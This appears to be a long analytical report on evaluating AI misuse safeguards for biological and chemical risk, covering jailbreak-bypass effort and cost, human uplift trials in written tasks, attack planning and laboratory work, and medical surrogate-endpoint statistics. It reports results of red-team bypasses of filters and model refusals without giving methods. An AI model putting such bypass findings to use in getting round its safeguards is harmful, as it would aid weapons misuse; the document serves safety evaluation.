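Zhu and colleagues also tested the filter models that Anthropic runs around its stronger Claude models. They disguised 25 harmful biology requests with each of their attacks and counted how many exchanges the filter let through. The strongest attack got through 92 to 100 per cent of the time on the three protected models and reduced their accuracy by less than 5 per cent. A second attack got through 84 per cent of the time on two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10 to 14 per cent. A few others got through at least half the time but reduced accuracy by roughly a third, and the rest almost never got through.

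This filter is probably strong against most attackers, and an average over all the attacks would make it look strong. But an attacker needs only one method that works, so the most useful figure for judging the risk from a determined attacker is the result of the best attack, together with the resources needed to find it. A developer can also retrain a filter against a known attack, so a result like this one describes the filter as it was on the day of the test.

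For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. Their resistance was shown only for the budget tested, and a richer or luckier attacker might still succeed.

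AISI measures how long its specialists take to bypass a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Finding a bypass for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one as on the other. Computer Weekly reported that the time to find a universal bypass had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. That is real progress, but several hours is not long for someone planning a biological attack. AISI found universal bypasses in every system it tested, and the time needed was rising only for certain models and kinds of request.

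### Whether effort is a better proxy than rate

Measuring the effort needed to defeat a model's refusals has clear advantages over counting them. Two models that both decline 99 per cent of a fixed list get the same score, yet a specialist might defeat one in ten minutes and need a working day for the other. A tester who measures effort changes tactics after each failure, as an attacker would. The result is in hours or dollars, so it can be compared with the time or money an attacker has available. Clymer and colleagues need this kind of figure to calculate risk.

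However, luck strongly affects these measurements. Suppose a bypass is equally likely to turn up in any hour of searching, and a team makes one search on each of two equally secure models. The newer model will appear at least three times as hard to defeat in a quarter of these comparisons, and at least 40 times as hard in one out of 41. A 40-fold difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a threefold difference means very little unless several teams have repeated the search.

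The effort needed to find a bypass can also fall without any change to the safeguard, for example when attackers get better AI tools for the search. More importantly, only the first person has to do the work of finding it, as with retraining an open-weight model. Once a specialist posts a universal bypass online, a novice can use it until the developer blocks it. How well the safeguard stops novices then depends on how quickly bypasses spread and how quickly the developer responds, and the hours an expert needs to find one don't measure either.

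The effort needed to bypass refusals is probably the better proxy for a skilled attacker using a model that stays on the developer's servers, as long as testers also report how good the answers are after the bypass. The plain refusal rate may be just as good for a casual user who gives up after one or two refusals, and it is much easier to measure. Novices may not meet many refusals, since participants in one biology trial reported that safeguards had hardly hindered them.

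## What trials with people have found

Researchers have tested whether models help people answer difficult biology questions, write plans, and carry out laboratory procedures. The models helped considerably with questions and somewhat with plans. In the largest laboratory trial, they made no detectable difference to how many people finished. Nearly all these trials compared people who had a model with people who did not, so they measured uplift, not how much of it a safeguard removes.

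Trials with people are fairly new. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported one. It omitted an older OpenAI trial of GPT-4, and several larger trials have appeared since. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and the other also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed.

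### Answering questions

The clearest gains came on written questions and computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on eight sets of tasks, from multiple-choice questions about handling pathogens to programming simulated laboratory equipment. Ten of them, mostly from subjects such as English and psychology, alternated between working with models and working with the internet alone, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 could program, and most did a single coding task under one condition. Time limits ran from an hour and a half to 13 hours.

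People without models got about 5 per cent of the answers right, and people with models got about 17 per cent, which is 12 percentage points higher, or about 3.4 times as many. The paper describes the second group as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in the two groups.

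On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without. Expert virologists using the internet had scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90, which may explain part of the novices' lead.

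Models gave no advantage on one long virology task, where people scored 53 per cent with them and 58 per cent without. Everyone doing the task had been given the published paper that describes the method, so the researchers suspect that it tested reading rather than searching the literature. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' remark that someone who can find the right paper may not need a model. However, only about fifteen people did the task, and an error in the instructions affected part of the scoring.

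According to the study's abstract, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, but nobody seems to have asked them this directly. The figure is the share of people using models whose written responses showed no sign of trouble with safeguards, according to an automatic analysis. A person could meet a refusal, rephrase the question and never mention it. The same analysis found signs of a model's refusal in the responses of 24.7 per cent of people with models, but also in those of 22.1 per cent of people without models, who could not have met such a refusal. The safeguards probably did not hinder people much, given how well those with models did, but the 89.6 per cent figure is weak evidence for this.

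### Writing plans and protocols

Planning an attack is closer to misuse than answering test questions, because the person has to decide what to ask the model and combine its replies. Early trials found that access to a model had little effect. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND study that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a model from the summer of 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published in 2024, also compared internet access with and without the model, among 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. People with the model scored slightly higher, but the differences could have been due to chance.

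In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a much larger study by Amazon, with 527 participants spread over chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. For each kind of weapon, about 45 people wrote a plan using a search engine, and about as many wrote one with the model. A third group wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another. Experts then rated each plan four to six times without knowing whether its author had used the model.

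The radiological plans met Amazon's standard for material uplift, but the chemical, biological and nuclear plans did not. In the chemical scenario, the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans, which includes avoiding detection, but did not improve the science. In at least one scenario, the model changed the ratings of new plans and revised plans in opposite directions. The model may still have provided some uplift for biology, because a real improvement could fall short of Amazon's demanding standard.

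The experts also rated the model's teaching, and judged it to be at expert level or better in 69 per cent of the chemical cases they rated and 19 per cent of the biological ones. Amazon's threshold for concern was 10 per cent. A test of the model's output alone would therefore have raised concern about all four kinds of weapon, but the comparison between people with and without the model confirmed material uplift for one.

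Anthropic has run trials with better-trained people. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), it gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve people used Mythos Preview without its safeguards, and their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures. Ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet.

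Nobody in the trial wrote a complete protocol, and even the best one had two critical failures. If one failure is enough to ruin the procedure, a protocol with four is no more likely to work than one with seven. The model improved the biologists' plans, but there is no evidence from the trial that it raised anyone's chance of success above zero. It may have brought some of them closer to the point where a little more help would give them a chance.

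The system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a chemistry trial in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but three people are a very small sample for measuring what chemists can do without the model. In a biology trial for the same card, which had no comparison group, five teams wrote plans for a catastrophic attack. Each team had a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps.

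Anthropic's strongest sign of expert-level help came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed ways to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the general teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic interpreted as evidence that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if all six teams had been equally good, general teams would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, although Anthropic notes that graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

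Every team in these exercises had a model, so neither exercise measured uplift. But graders estimated that the work from the Mythos 5 exercise, on which the teams spent 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If that estimate is roughly right, the model saved a lot of time, which a trial that counts only successes would not measure.

### Working in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with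 the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours each weekday in the laboratory. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. Together they represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or showed them how to use the equipment. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

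Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, but with so few successes, the true figure could be between about −10 and +7.

Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of people without. This difference was just short of statistical significance. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7 per cent against 62.5 per cent) and statistically significant.

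After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that models help at all at about 85 per cent. Combining the tasks is a reasonable way to use sparse data, but the result is less convincing than one from an analysis planned in advance.

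People with models also got further before they failed. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group completed the step. Whether this matters for misuse depends on what happens after eight weeks. Someone with a year to work might eventually succeed because of this early progress, or might get stuck at the same difficult step a few weeks sooner.

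In the Los Alamos pilot, ten volunteers tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, five with ChatGPT and five without. On the first try, three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a lead at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in four. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three of the five people without ChatGPT had succeeded after two tries, but their account describes only two successes, one on each try. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the trial probably overstates what either group could have done alone. The researchers' observations are more useful than these counts. For example, an early version of the set-up, which used a model that handled video and speech, repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

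### What forecasters expected

The result of the Boston trial surprised most people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before anyone knew the results, the respondents estimated what share of each group in the trial would complete the three core tasks. The table gives their median forecasts and the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

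| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Assumption in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the largest errors, mainly about what novices can do without a model. They expected models to raise success by a third, while the superforecasters expected success to double. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. But with only 17 virologists, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

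Parry and colleagues also asked about the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. Sixty-five people answered again after learning the trial's results, and their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. It rose to 0.7 per cent when the researchers asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of people with models succeeded and 5 per cent of people without. These forecasters evidently thought that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would about double the risk of a disaster. If they are right, a safeguard that halved novices' success there would reduce the risk by much less than half. These are only opinions, and the same people had just misjudged a much simpler question.

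The median forecast was that, if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7 per cent of people with access to models would succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. Models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, and forecasters have often underestimated how fast models' test scores would rise, but it isn't clear that laboratory results will improve along with the scores.

### Why written tests and laboratory results disagree

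Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes how models mostly scored below expert level on public biology tests in early 2023 but later achieved near-perfect scores on most of them. Novices with such models answer questions much better than novices without them. Yet in the Boston laboratory, people with models were no more likely to finish their tasks than people without them.

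Low completion rates explain some of this. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

But the trial would probably have detected a benefit as large as the one on written tasks. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, the success rate would have risen from 6.6 per cent to about 23 per cent, or 17 or 18 of the 77 people with models, but only four succeeded. The true effect in the laboratory was almost certainly smaller than the effect on written tasks, at least for these people and these models.

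A likely reason is that much laboratory skill is hard to put into words. Keeping a cell culture free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy takes practice, and a demonstration may teach it better than text. Both groups in the Boston trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models came to rate them as less helpful, while participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

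Help with one step can also add little to the chance of completing a long procedure. In an invented example, a novice has a 50 per cent chance of growing the cells, 30 per cent of assembling the DNA and 40 per cent of producing the virus. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 6 per cent. If a model raises the first figure to 65 per cent and doesn't change the others, the total rises only to 7.8 per cent. Something like this may have happened in Boston. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with models ordered their materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones.

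People also used the models less effectively than they could have. On a test of practical molecular biology, models working alone scored 49 per cent, while novices using models scored 25 per cent. Even Anthropic's biologists with doctorates did slightly worse writing a protocol with Mythos Preview (4.3 critical failures on average) than the model did writing it alone (4.0). In Boston, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, though a picture is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. The heaviest users succeeded at growing cells no more often than the lightest, but this comparison may mislead because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help.

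A user's background affects how much a model's mistakes set them back. In testing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. A test question written by an expert already contains the right terms and the relevant facts, which a novice in the laboratory has to supply. None of the trials described here gave trained biologists a model and measured their success in a laboratory. The gap between written and laboratory performance might be much narrower for them, since they already have the manual skills that novices lack.

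Finally, the trials set different tasks and defined success differently. A multiple-choice question has one right answer and takes an hour or so, a plan can earn partial credit, and a virus sample passes or fails depending on whether it contains enough virus. Some of the apparent decline in uplift from questions to plans to laboratory work may therefore reflect the scoring. Only a trial that measured the same people, with the same model, at all three stages could show how much uplift declines between them.

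### Trials that vary the model but not the safeguard

The trials above with a comparison group varied whether people had a model or which model they had, but none varied whether the model had a safeguard. Nobody in the Boston trial used a version with all its safeguards, so the trial cannot show whether the missing classifiers would have changed anything.

The uplift measured in Boston does, however, limit how much a safeguard could have achieved. Someone whose model refuses or has forgotten everything relevant can still use the internet, so a safeguard should reduce the success rate by no more than the model's uplift. That uplift was at most about 7 percentage points and may well have been zero. Filtering, unlearning or refusals could have cut the models' scores on hazardous biology to chance without preventing any successes among these novices. The same safeguard might prevent many successes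 with a stronger model or a more skilled user.

A removal effect could exceed the uplift only if the guarded model left people worse off than having no model at all. *LLM Novice Uplift* suggests that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a refusal sends a determined user elsewhere while a wrong answer wastes their time. The study did not assign anyone to receive misleading answers, so this remains a conjecture. Such answers would also mislead vaccine scientists who ask similar questions.

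The novices who answered written questions are the opposite case. They gained 12 points with safeguards in place, so 12 points is the uplift that remained. How much uplift the safeguards removed is unknown, because without them the novices might have gained 12 points, which would make the reduction zero, or 30, which would make it 18. Subtracting one trial's result from another's can't provide an estimate either, because the trials also differ in their participants, tasks and models.

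Anthropic's tests come close to the missing comparison. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company says that refusals can lower results in red teaming, uplift trials and some automatic tests, so it used an earlier version without safeguards for much of this work. That is a sensible way to find out how dangerous a model could be, but judging the safeguards requires measuring how much they reduce performance. Anthropic also says that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because such trials are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. It could easily skip a trial of a safeguarded version of an already tested model for the same reason.

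Amazon changed the safeguards between two rounds of tests on its model, adding examples of the radiological risks to the training and updating the content filter. But Gupta and colleagues report only the verdict from the second round, not the ratings, so readers cannot calculate how far the uplift fell.

A 2024 Anthropic trial was an early exception. It divided 30 experts among three groups, one with a guarded model and another with an unguarded one, so the difference between those two groups' results directly estimates the removal effect. Accounts of Anthropic's testing that year differ. Gupta and colleagues describe its evaluation of Claude 3 Opus as qualitative judgements without control groups. But they describe OpenAI's GPT-4 trial the same way, and that trial did have an internet-only group, so they may be wrong about Anthropic too.

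The comparison was the right one, but the trial was too small to detect anything except a very large effect. If each group had ten people and nobody with the guarded model completed a task, at least five people with the unguarded model would have had to complete it for the difference to be statistically significant. That is a removal effect of 50 percentage points. Grading the work on a scale would have helped somewhat, but for the trial to have a good chance of detecting a difference, the average person with the unguarded model would still have had to outscore about nine in ten of those with the guarded one. The real effect was probably much smaller, because the RAND and OpenAI trials of that period found no clear benefit from having a model. A trial with ten experts per group would most likely have shown no significant difference whether the safeguard removed all of the uplift or none.

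## Testing whether the score predicts the outcome

Medical statisticians have developed several ways to test whether changes in a surrogate endpoint, such as a patient's cholesterol, predict changes in the outcome. AI researchers can use most of them, but some of the easier tests are ruled out because a benchmark score belongs to a model rather than to each person using it. Below, *Z* is 1 for people who get the safeguarded model and 0 for people who get the unmodified one, *S* is the score or other proxy, and *T* is 1 if the person succeeds at the task and 0 otherwise.

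### Prentice's four conditions

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). He wanted to reserve the word "surrogate" for measurements that give a valid test of whether a treatment affects the true outcome at all. Researchers usually check this through four conditions:

1. The safeguard changes the success rate: P(*T* | *Z*) ≠ P(*T*).
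2. The safeguard changes the proxy: P(*S* | *Z*) ≠ P(*S*).
3. The proxy is related to success: P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*).
4. Among people with the same value of the proxy, the safeguard makes no difference to success: P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the proxy to capture the safeguard's whole effect on the outcome. In a hypothetical trial, the proxy is whether a participant gets usable help from the model. With the unmodified model, 60 per cent of participants get usable help, compared with 20 per cent with the safeguarded model. In both groups, 20 per cent of those who get help succeed, as do 5 per cent of those who don't. The overall success rate is therefore 14 per cent with the unmodified model and 8 per cent with the safeguarded one. All four conditions hold because the safeguard lowers success only by reducing how many people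 get help.

Now suppose that getting past the safeguard makes the answers worse, so that only 15 per cent of the people who got help from the safeguarded model succeed. The fourth condition fails, because people who got help succeed less often with the safeguarded model than with the other one. The safeguard's effect is now 7 percentage points instead of 6. Usable help is still a fairly good proxy, because it misses only a small part of that effect.

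A trial can disprove the fourth condition but cannot prove it. Researchers test the condition by looking for a remaining difference between the groups, and a small trial will often miss a difference that exists. With 20 people in each group, almost any proxy would pass. The test can also reject a proxy that meets the condition. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* (Callegaro and Tibaldi, 2019) simulated trials in which an immune measurement explained all of the vaccine's effect. When the vaccine was about 95 per cent effective, the standard analysis wrongly found a remaining effect in 34 per cent of the simulations, because it assumed the wrong shape for the relationship between the measurement and the disease.

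Prentice's first two conditions are also a problem, because they require the treatment to have a detectable effect on both the surrogate and the outcome. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, applied the conditions to five sets of medical data. In four of them, the treatment had no statistically significant effect on the surrogate, the outcome or both, so the test failed before reaching the fourth condition. If a safeguard changes neither the score nor people's success, that result is consistent with the score being a good predictor, but the conditions don't count it as evidence. Manyara and colleagues describe Prentice's conditions as important conceptually but of limited use in practice.

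### The proportion explained

Instead of asking whether a proxy captures all of a treatment's effect, one can ask how much it captures. The usual measure compares the treatment's total effect on the outcome, β, with the effect that remains among people who have the same value of the proxy, β_S:

*Proportion explained* = (β − β_S) / β

If a safeguard lowers success by 7.5 percentage points overall, but by only 1.5 points among people who got the same amount of help, the proportion of the effect explained by the amount of help is (7.5 − 1.5) / 7.5, or 80 per cent.

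The formula assumes that the remaining effect is the same for everyone. In the example where bypassed answers were worse, the remaining effect was 5 points for people who got help and zero for everyone else, so there is no single figure to use for β_S. The result is also very unstable when the total effect is small, because the formula divides by that effect. In the advanced colorectal cancer data that Molenberghs and colleagues analysed, the proportion explained was 0.51, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.97 to 5.99. For ovarian cancer it was 1.34, although a true proportion cannot exceed 1.

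Molenberghs and colleagues worry less about the wide intervals than that the "proportion explained" is not really a proportion. It mixes the association between surrogate and outcome in individual patients, the relative size of the treatment's effects on the two, and how much each varies from person to person. They construct a case in which the surrogate and treatment together predict every patient's outcome exactly, yet the proportion explained can take any positive value. The same problem applies to a safeguard trial, with less data, since the removal effect may be only a few points and success rates are likely to be low.

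### What the same person would have done with the other model

Principal stratification, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, groups participants by what their proxy result would be with the unmodified model and with the safeguarded model. A trial can show only one of these two results for each person. In the invented trial, some people would get usable help from either model, some from neither, some only from the unmodified model, and perhaps a few only from the safeguarded one.

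Frangakis and Rubin required a surrogate to have "causal necessity": the treatment can affect the outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. For a safeguard, people who would get the same help from both models must have the same chance of success with both. A safeguard that deters people with a warning, or bans them after they have got what they need for one step, could violate this condition. Weir and Taylor explain that the surrogate also had to predict the outcome well in a future study that measured only the surrogate.

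The weakness is that nobody can see which group a person belongs to. In the invented trial, 60 per cent of people given the unmodified model got help, as did 20 per cent of those given the safeguarded model. The share of people who would get help only from the unmodified model could be 40 per cent, but it could also be 60 per cent if the unmodified model would have failed everyone the safeguarded model helped. A larger trial would not settle this. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that even infinitely many randomised trials could not reveal how the two effects are related in individuals without further assumptions.

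AI researchers can partly get around this problem in a way that doctors can't. They can put a participant's first question to the other version of the model and see what help it would have given. But a different first reply would have led the participant to ask different follow-up questions, so this method works better for short tasks than for eight weeks in a laboratory.

### When the score improves and success rises

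A safeguard can reduce the number of harmful answers and still raise the rate of successful misuse, even when harmful answers are positively correlated with success. *Criteria for surrogate end points* calls this the surrogate paradox and shows that it can occur even with surrogates that meet the standard definitions, including the one based on principal stratification. The heart-rhythm drugs encainide and flecainide are the best-known medical example.

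Substitution could produce the same result in AI. In the invented figures below, 1,000 people try a task with model A, and another 1,000 try it with a safeguarded version of A. Everyone can also use a stronger model, B. People who get vague answers from the unmodified A go back to searching the web, but more than half of those who get a plain refusal look for another model and find B.

| What participants did | Successes with unmodified A | Successes with safeguarded A |
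|---|---|---|
| Got a harmful answer from A | 100 of 500 | 20 of 100 |
| Got none and moved to B | – | 125 of 500 |
| Got none and used the web | 20 of 500 | 16 of 400 |
| Total | 120 of 1,000 | 161 of 1,000 |

With the safeguard, the share of people who get a harmful answer from A falls from 50 to 10 per cent. In both groups, people who get such an answer succeed more often than those who don't, but the overall success rate rises from 12.0 to 16.1 per cent with the safeguard. A trial that barred participants from using B would have missed this increase. If everyone who didn't get a harmful answer from A had used the web, 56 people in the safeguarded group would have succeeded, and the safeguard would have appeared to cut success by more than half.

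The paradox depends on people not already using the better tool. That seems more plausible for novices, who may stay with the first chatbot they try, than for determined attackers who have compared several. Switching probably cancels only part of the benefit much more often than it produces the full paradox.

Statistical checks reduce this risk, but *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that a surrogate can pass the usual tests and still improve under a treatment that makes the outcome worse. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, estimate how likely that is. They use one study that measured both surrogate and outcome, and a new study that measured only the surrogate. They then calculate how often the new study's treatment would prove harmful if the relationship between surrogate and outcome differed somewhat from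 that in the first study. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, extend this to several earlier studies. The estimate depends on how large a difference one allows, and for AI that should include any change caused by the arrival of better rival models.

### Why one trial cannot validate a benchmark score

In a drug trial, cholesterol levels vary from patient to patient, so researchers can check whether patients with lower cholesterol do better within the same treatment group. They can't make this comparison in a safeguard trial, because everyone in a group uses the same model and so has the same score. If the unmodified model scores 65 per cent on WMDP and the unlearned version scores 30, then *S* is 65 for everyone in one group and 30 for everyone in the other, so it gives no information beyond which group a person is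 in.

Prentice's fourth condition then holds automatically, because it compares people who have the same score but different models, and there are none. If the safeguard affects success, the other three conditions hold as well. Any other number that differs between the two models, such as file size, would also pass.

The ratio between the two effects in a single comparison is not enough to predict the effect of another safeguard. If the score falls by 35 points and success falls by 7, the ratio is 0.2 points of success for each point of score. In *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) proposed this kind of ratio, the relative effect, as one of two replacements for the proportion explained. But using it to predict another safeguard's effect requires the ratio to be the same for both safeguards, and a single comparison cannot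 show that. Margueritte and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, multiplying almost any measurement the treatment affects by a constant can reproduce the average effect on the outcome exactly.

Medical researchers with only one or two trials sometimes divide them by hospital and treat each hospital as a small trial. Molenberghs and colleagues did this with a trial of a treatment for age-related vision loss, using 36 centres as separate units. This works because the treatment's measured effect on the surrogate differs between centres. A model's benchmark score is the same at every site, so dividing a safeguard trial by site would give many estimates of the effect on success but only one change in the score. Researchers therefore need to vary the safeguard to validate a benchmark score.

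### Measuring the help each person received

Some measurements vary from person to person, so researchers can test them within a single trial. The most promising is the amount of usable help a participant received. Suppose a task has 20 necessary steps. Graders who don't know which model a participant used or whether the participant succeeded could read each transcript and count the steps for which the model gave correct and sufficiently specific instructions. Even in the same group, one person might have received help with 4 steps and another with 15.

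Researchers could then examine whether people who got more help succeeded more often, and whether the safeguard made any difference among people who got similar amounts of help. They should probably count only the help received early on, such as in the first week, because people who are stuck will keep collecting answers after the others have finished, as may have happened in Boston.

The more serious problem is that nobody assigns help at random. A skilled person asks better questions and is also better at the task, so help and success would go together even if the help were useless. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes how large the gap between predicting an outcome and changing it can be. Some patients with breast cancer have drug treatment before surgery, and some of them have no tumour left by the time of the operation. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients,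 those with no tumour left had less than half the rate of later relapse and similar events (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But treatments that cleared more tumours did not reliably prevent more of these events. Differences between treatments in how many tumours they cleared explained only 3 per cent of the variation in their longer-term effects.

Researchers can test participants' skill before the trial and compare people of similar ability, but they cannot be sure they have measured every relevant skill. Margueritte and colleagues warn about the same problem when researchers combine several measurements into a score by fitting them to the outcome. A score fitted this way from help received, time spent and number of questions may mainly identify capable people. Randomly varying how much the model helps each participant would be more convincing, because that part of the help would then be unrelated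 to skill.

Transcript measures also leave out whatever a participant learned from the web or from another model. They need reliable graders, and the automatic judges that Mahato tested often missed small but important differences between answers. The outcome also has to happen often enough to study. Only nine people in the Boston trial completed all three core tasks, which is too few for this kind of analysis, although many more succeeded at growing cells.

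A good transcript measure would connect the help people receive to their success, but a developer would still have to show that a lower WMDP score or a higher refusal rate means less help. This is easier to test, because researchers could measure help in sessions of an hour or two with many different models, and keep the long laboratory trials for linking that help to success.

### Comparing many safeguards

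The method that medical researchers now generally prefer uses many trials and looks at two levels separately. It grew out of the work of Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs. For safeguard *i* and person *j*, it can be written as

*Sᵢⱼ* = *aᵢ* + αᵢ*Zᵢⱼ* + error

*Tᵢⱼ* = *bᵢ* + βᵢ*Zᵢⱼ* + error

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the averages with the unmodified model, αᵢ is the safeguard's effect on the proxy, and βᵢ is its effect on success. At the individual level, researchers can correlate the two error terms to see whether people with an unusually high proxy value for their group also have an unusually good chance of success. At the trial level, they see how well αᵢ predicts βᵢ across safeguards. They usually report this as an R-squared, the share of the variation in βᵢ that αᵢ accounts for, which ranges from 0 (no prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction).

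A surrogate can predict outcomes well for individual patients but poorly across trials. Clearing the tumour before surgery was a strong predictor for individual breast cancer patients but had a trial-level R-squared of 0.03. For another surrogate, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, Buyse and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.85 with overall survival, based on eight trials of drugs for one type of early breast cancer, after excluding an outlying trial. A drug developer needs a strong trial-level association, and an AI developer needs the equivalent to claim that a lower score will reduce misuse.

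A benchmark score can be tested only at the trial level, not the individual level, because everyone in a group has the same *S*. Each safeguard provides one pair of numbers, the drop in the score and the drop in success. A single large trial could provide several pairs if it tested different safeguards in different groups.

A trial-level association can also weaken over time. For advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progresses once predicted survival almost perfectly, with an R-squared of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. Buyse and colleagues attribute declines like this to the growing number of effective treatments available after the disease progresses. Patients now do better after their first drug fails, so that drug's effect on progression matters less for survival. Better rival models could similarly weaken the link between a safeguard's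 score and misuse, since a refusal does little to stop a user if another model will answer. An R-squared measured when the alternatives were poor would then overstate how well the score predicts misuse.

### A worked example and the surrogate threshold effect

Suppose researchers have tested six safeguards, each in a trial that compared it with the same unmodified model. The figures are invented. The last column shows the prediction for each safeguard based on the other five.

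| Safeguard | Drop in score (points) | Drop in success (points) | Drop in success predicted from the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | −1.4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 2.1 |
| C | 15 | 4 | 3.0 |
| D | 20 | 3 | 5.2 |
| E | 25 | 8 | 5.9 |
| F | 30 | 8 | 8.3 |

The straight line that fits these six pairs best is

*Predicted drop in success* = −1.8 + 0.33 × *drop in score*

Each three-point drop in the score goes with a drop of about one point in the success rate. The R-squared is 0.83, but six pairs are too few to estimate it precisely. The correlation, which is the square root of R-squared, is 0.91, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.99. That corresponds to an R-squared between 0.14 and 0.98, so the score might predict the success rate almost perfectly or hardly at all. If the same correlation came from 20 safeguards, its confidence interval would narrow to between 0.78 and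 0.96.

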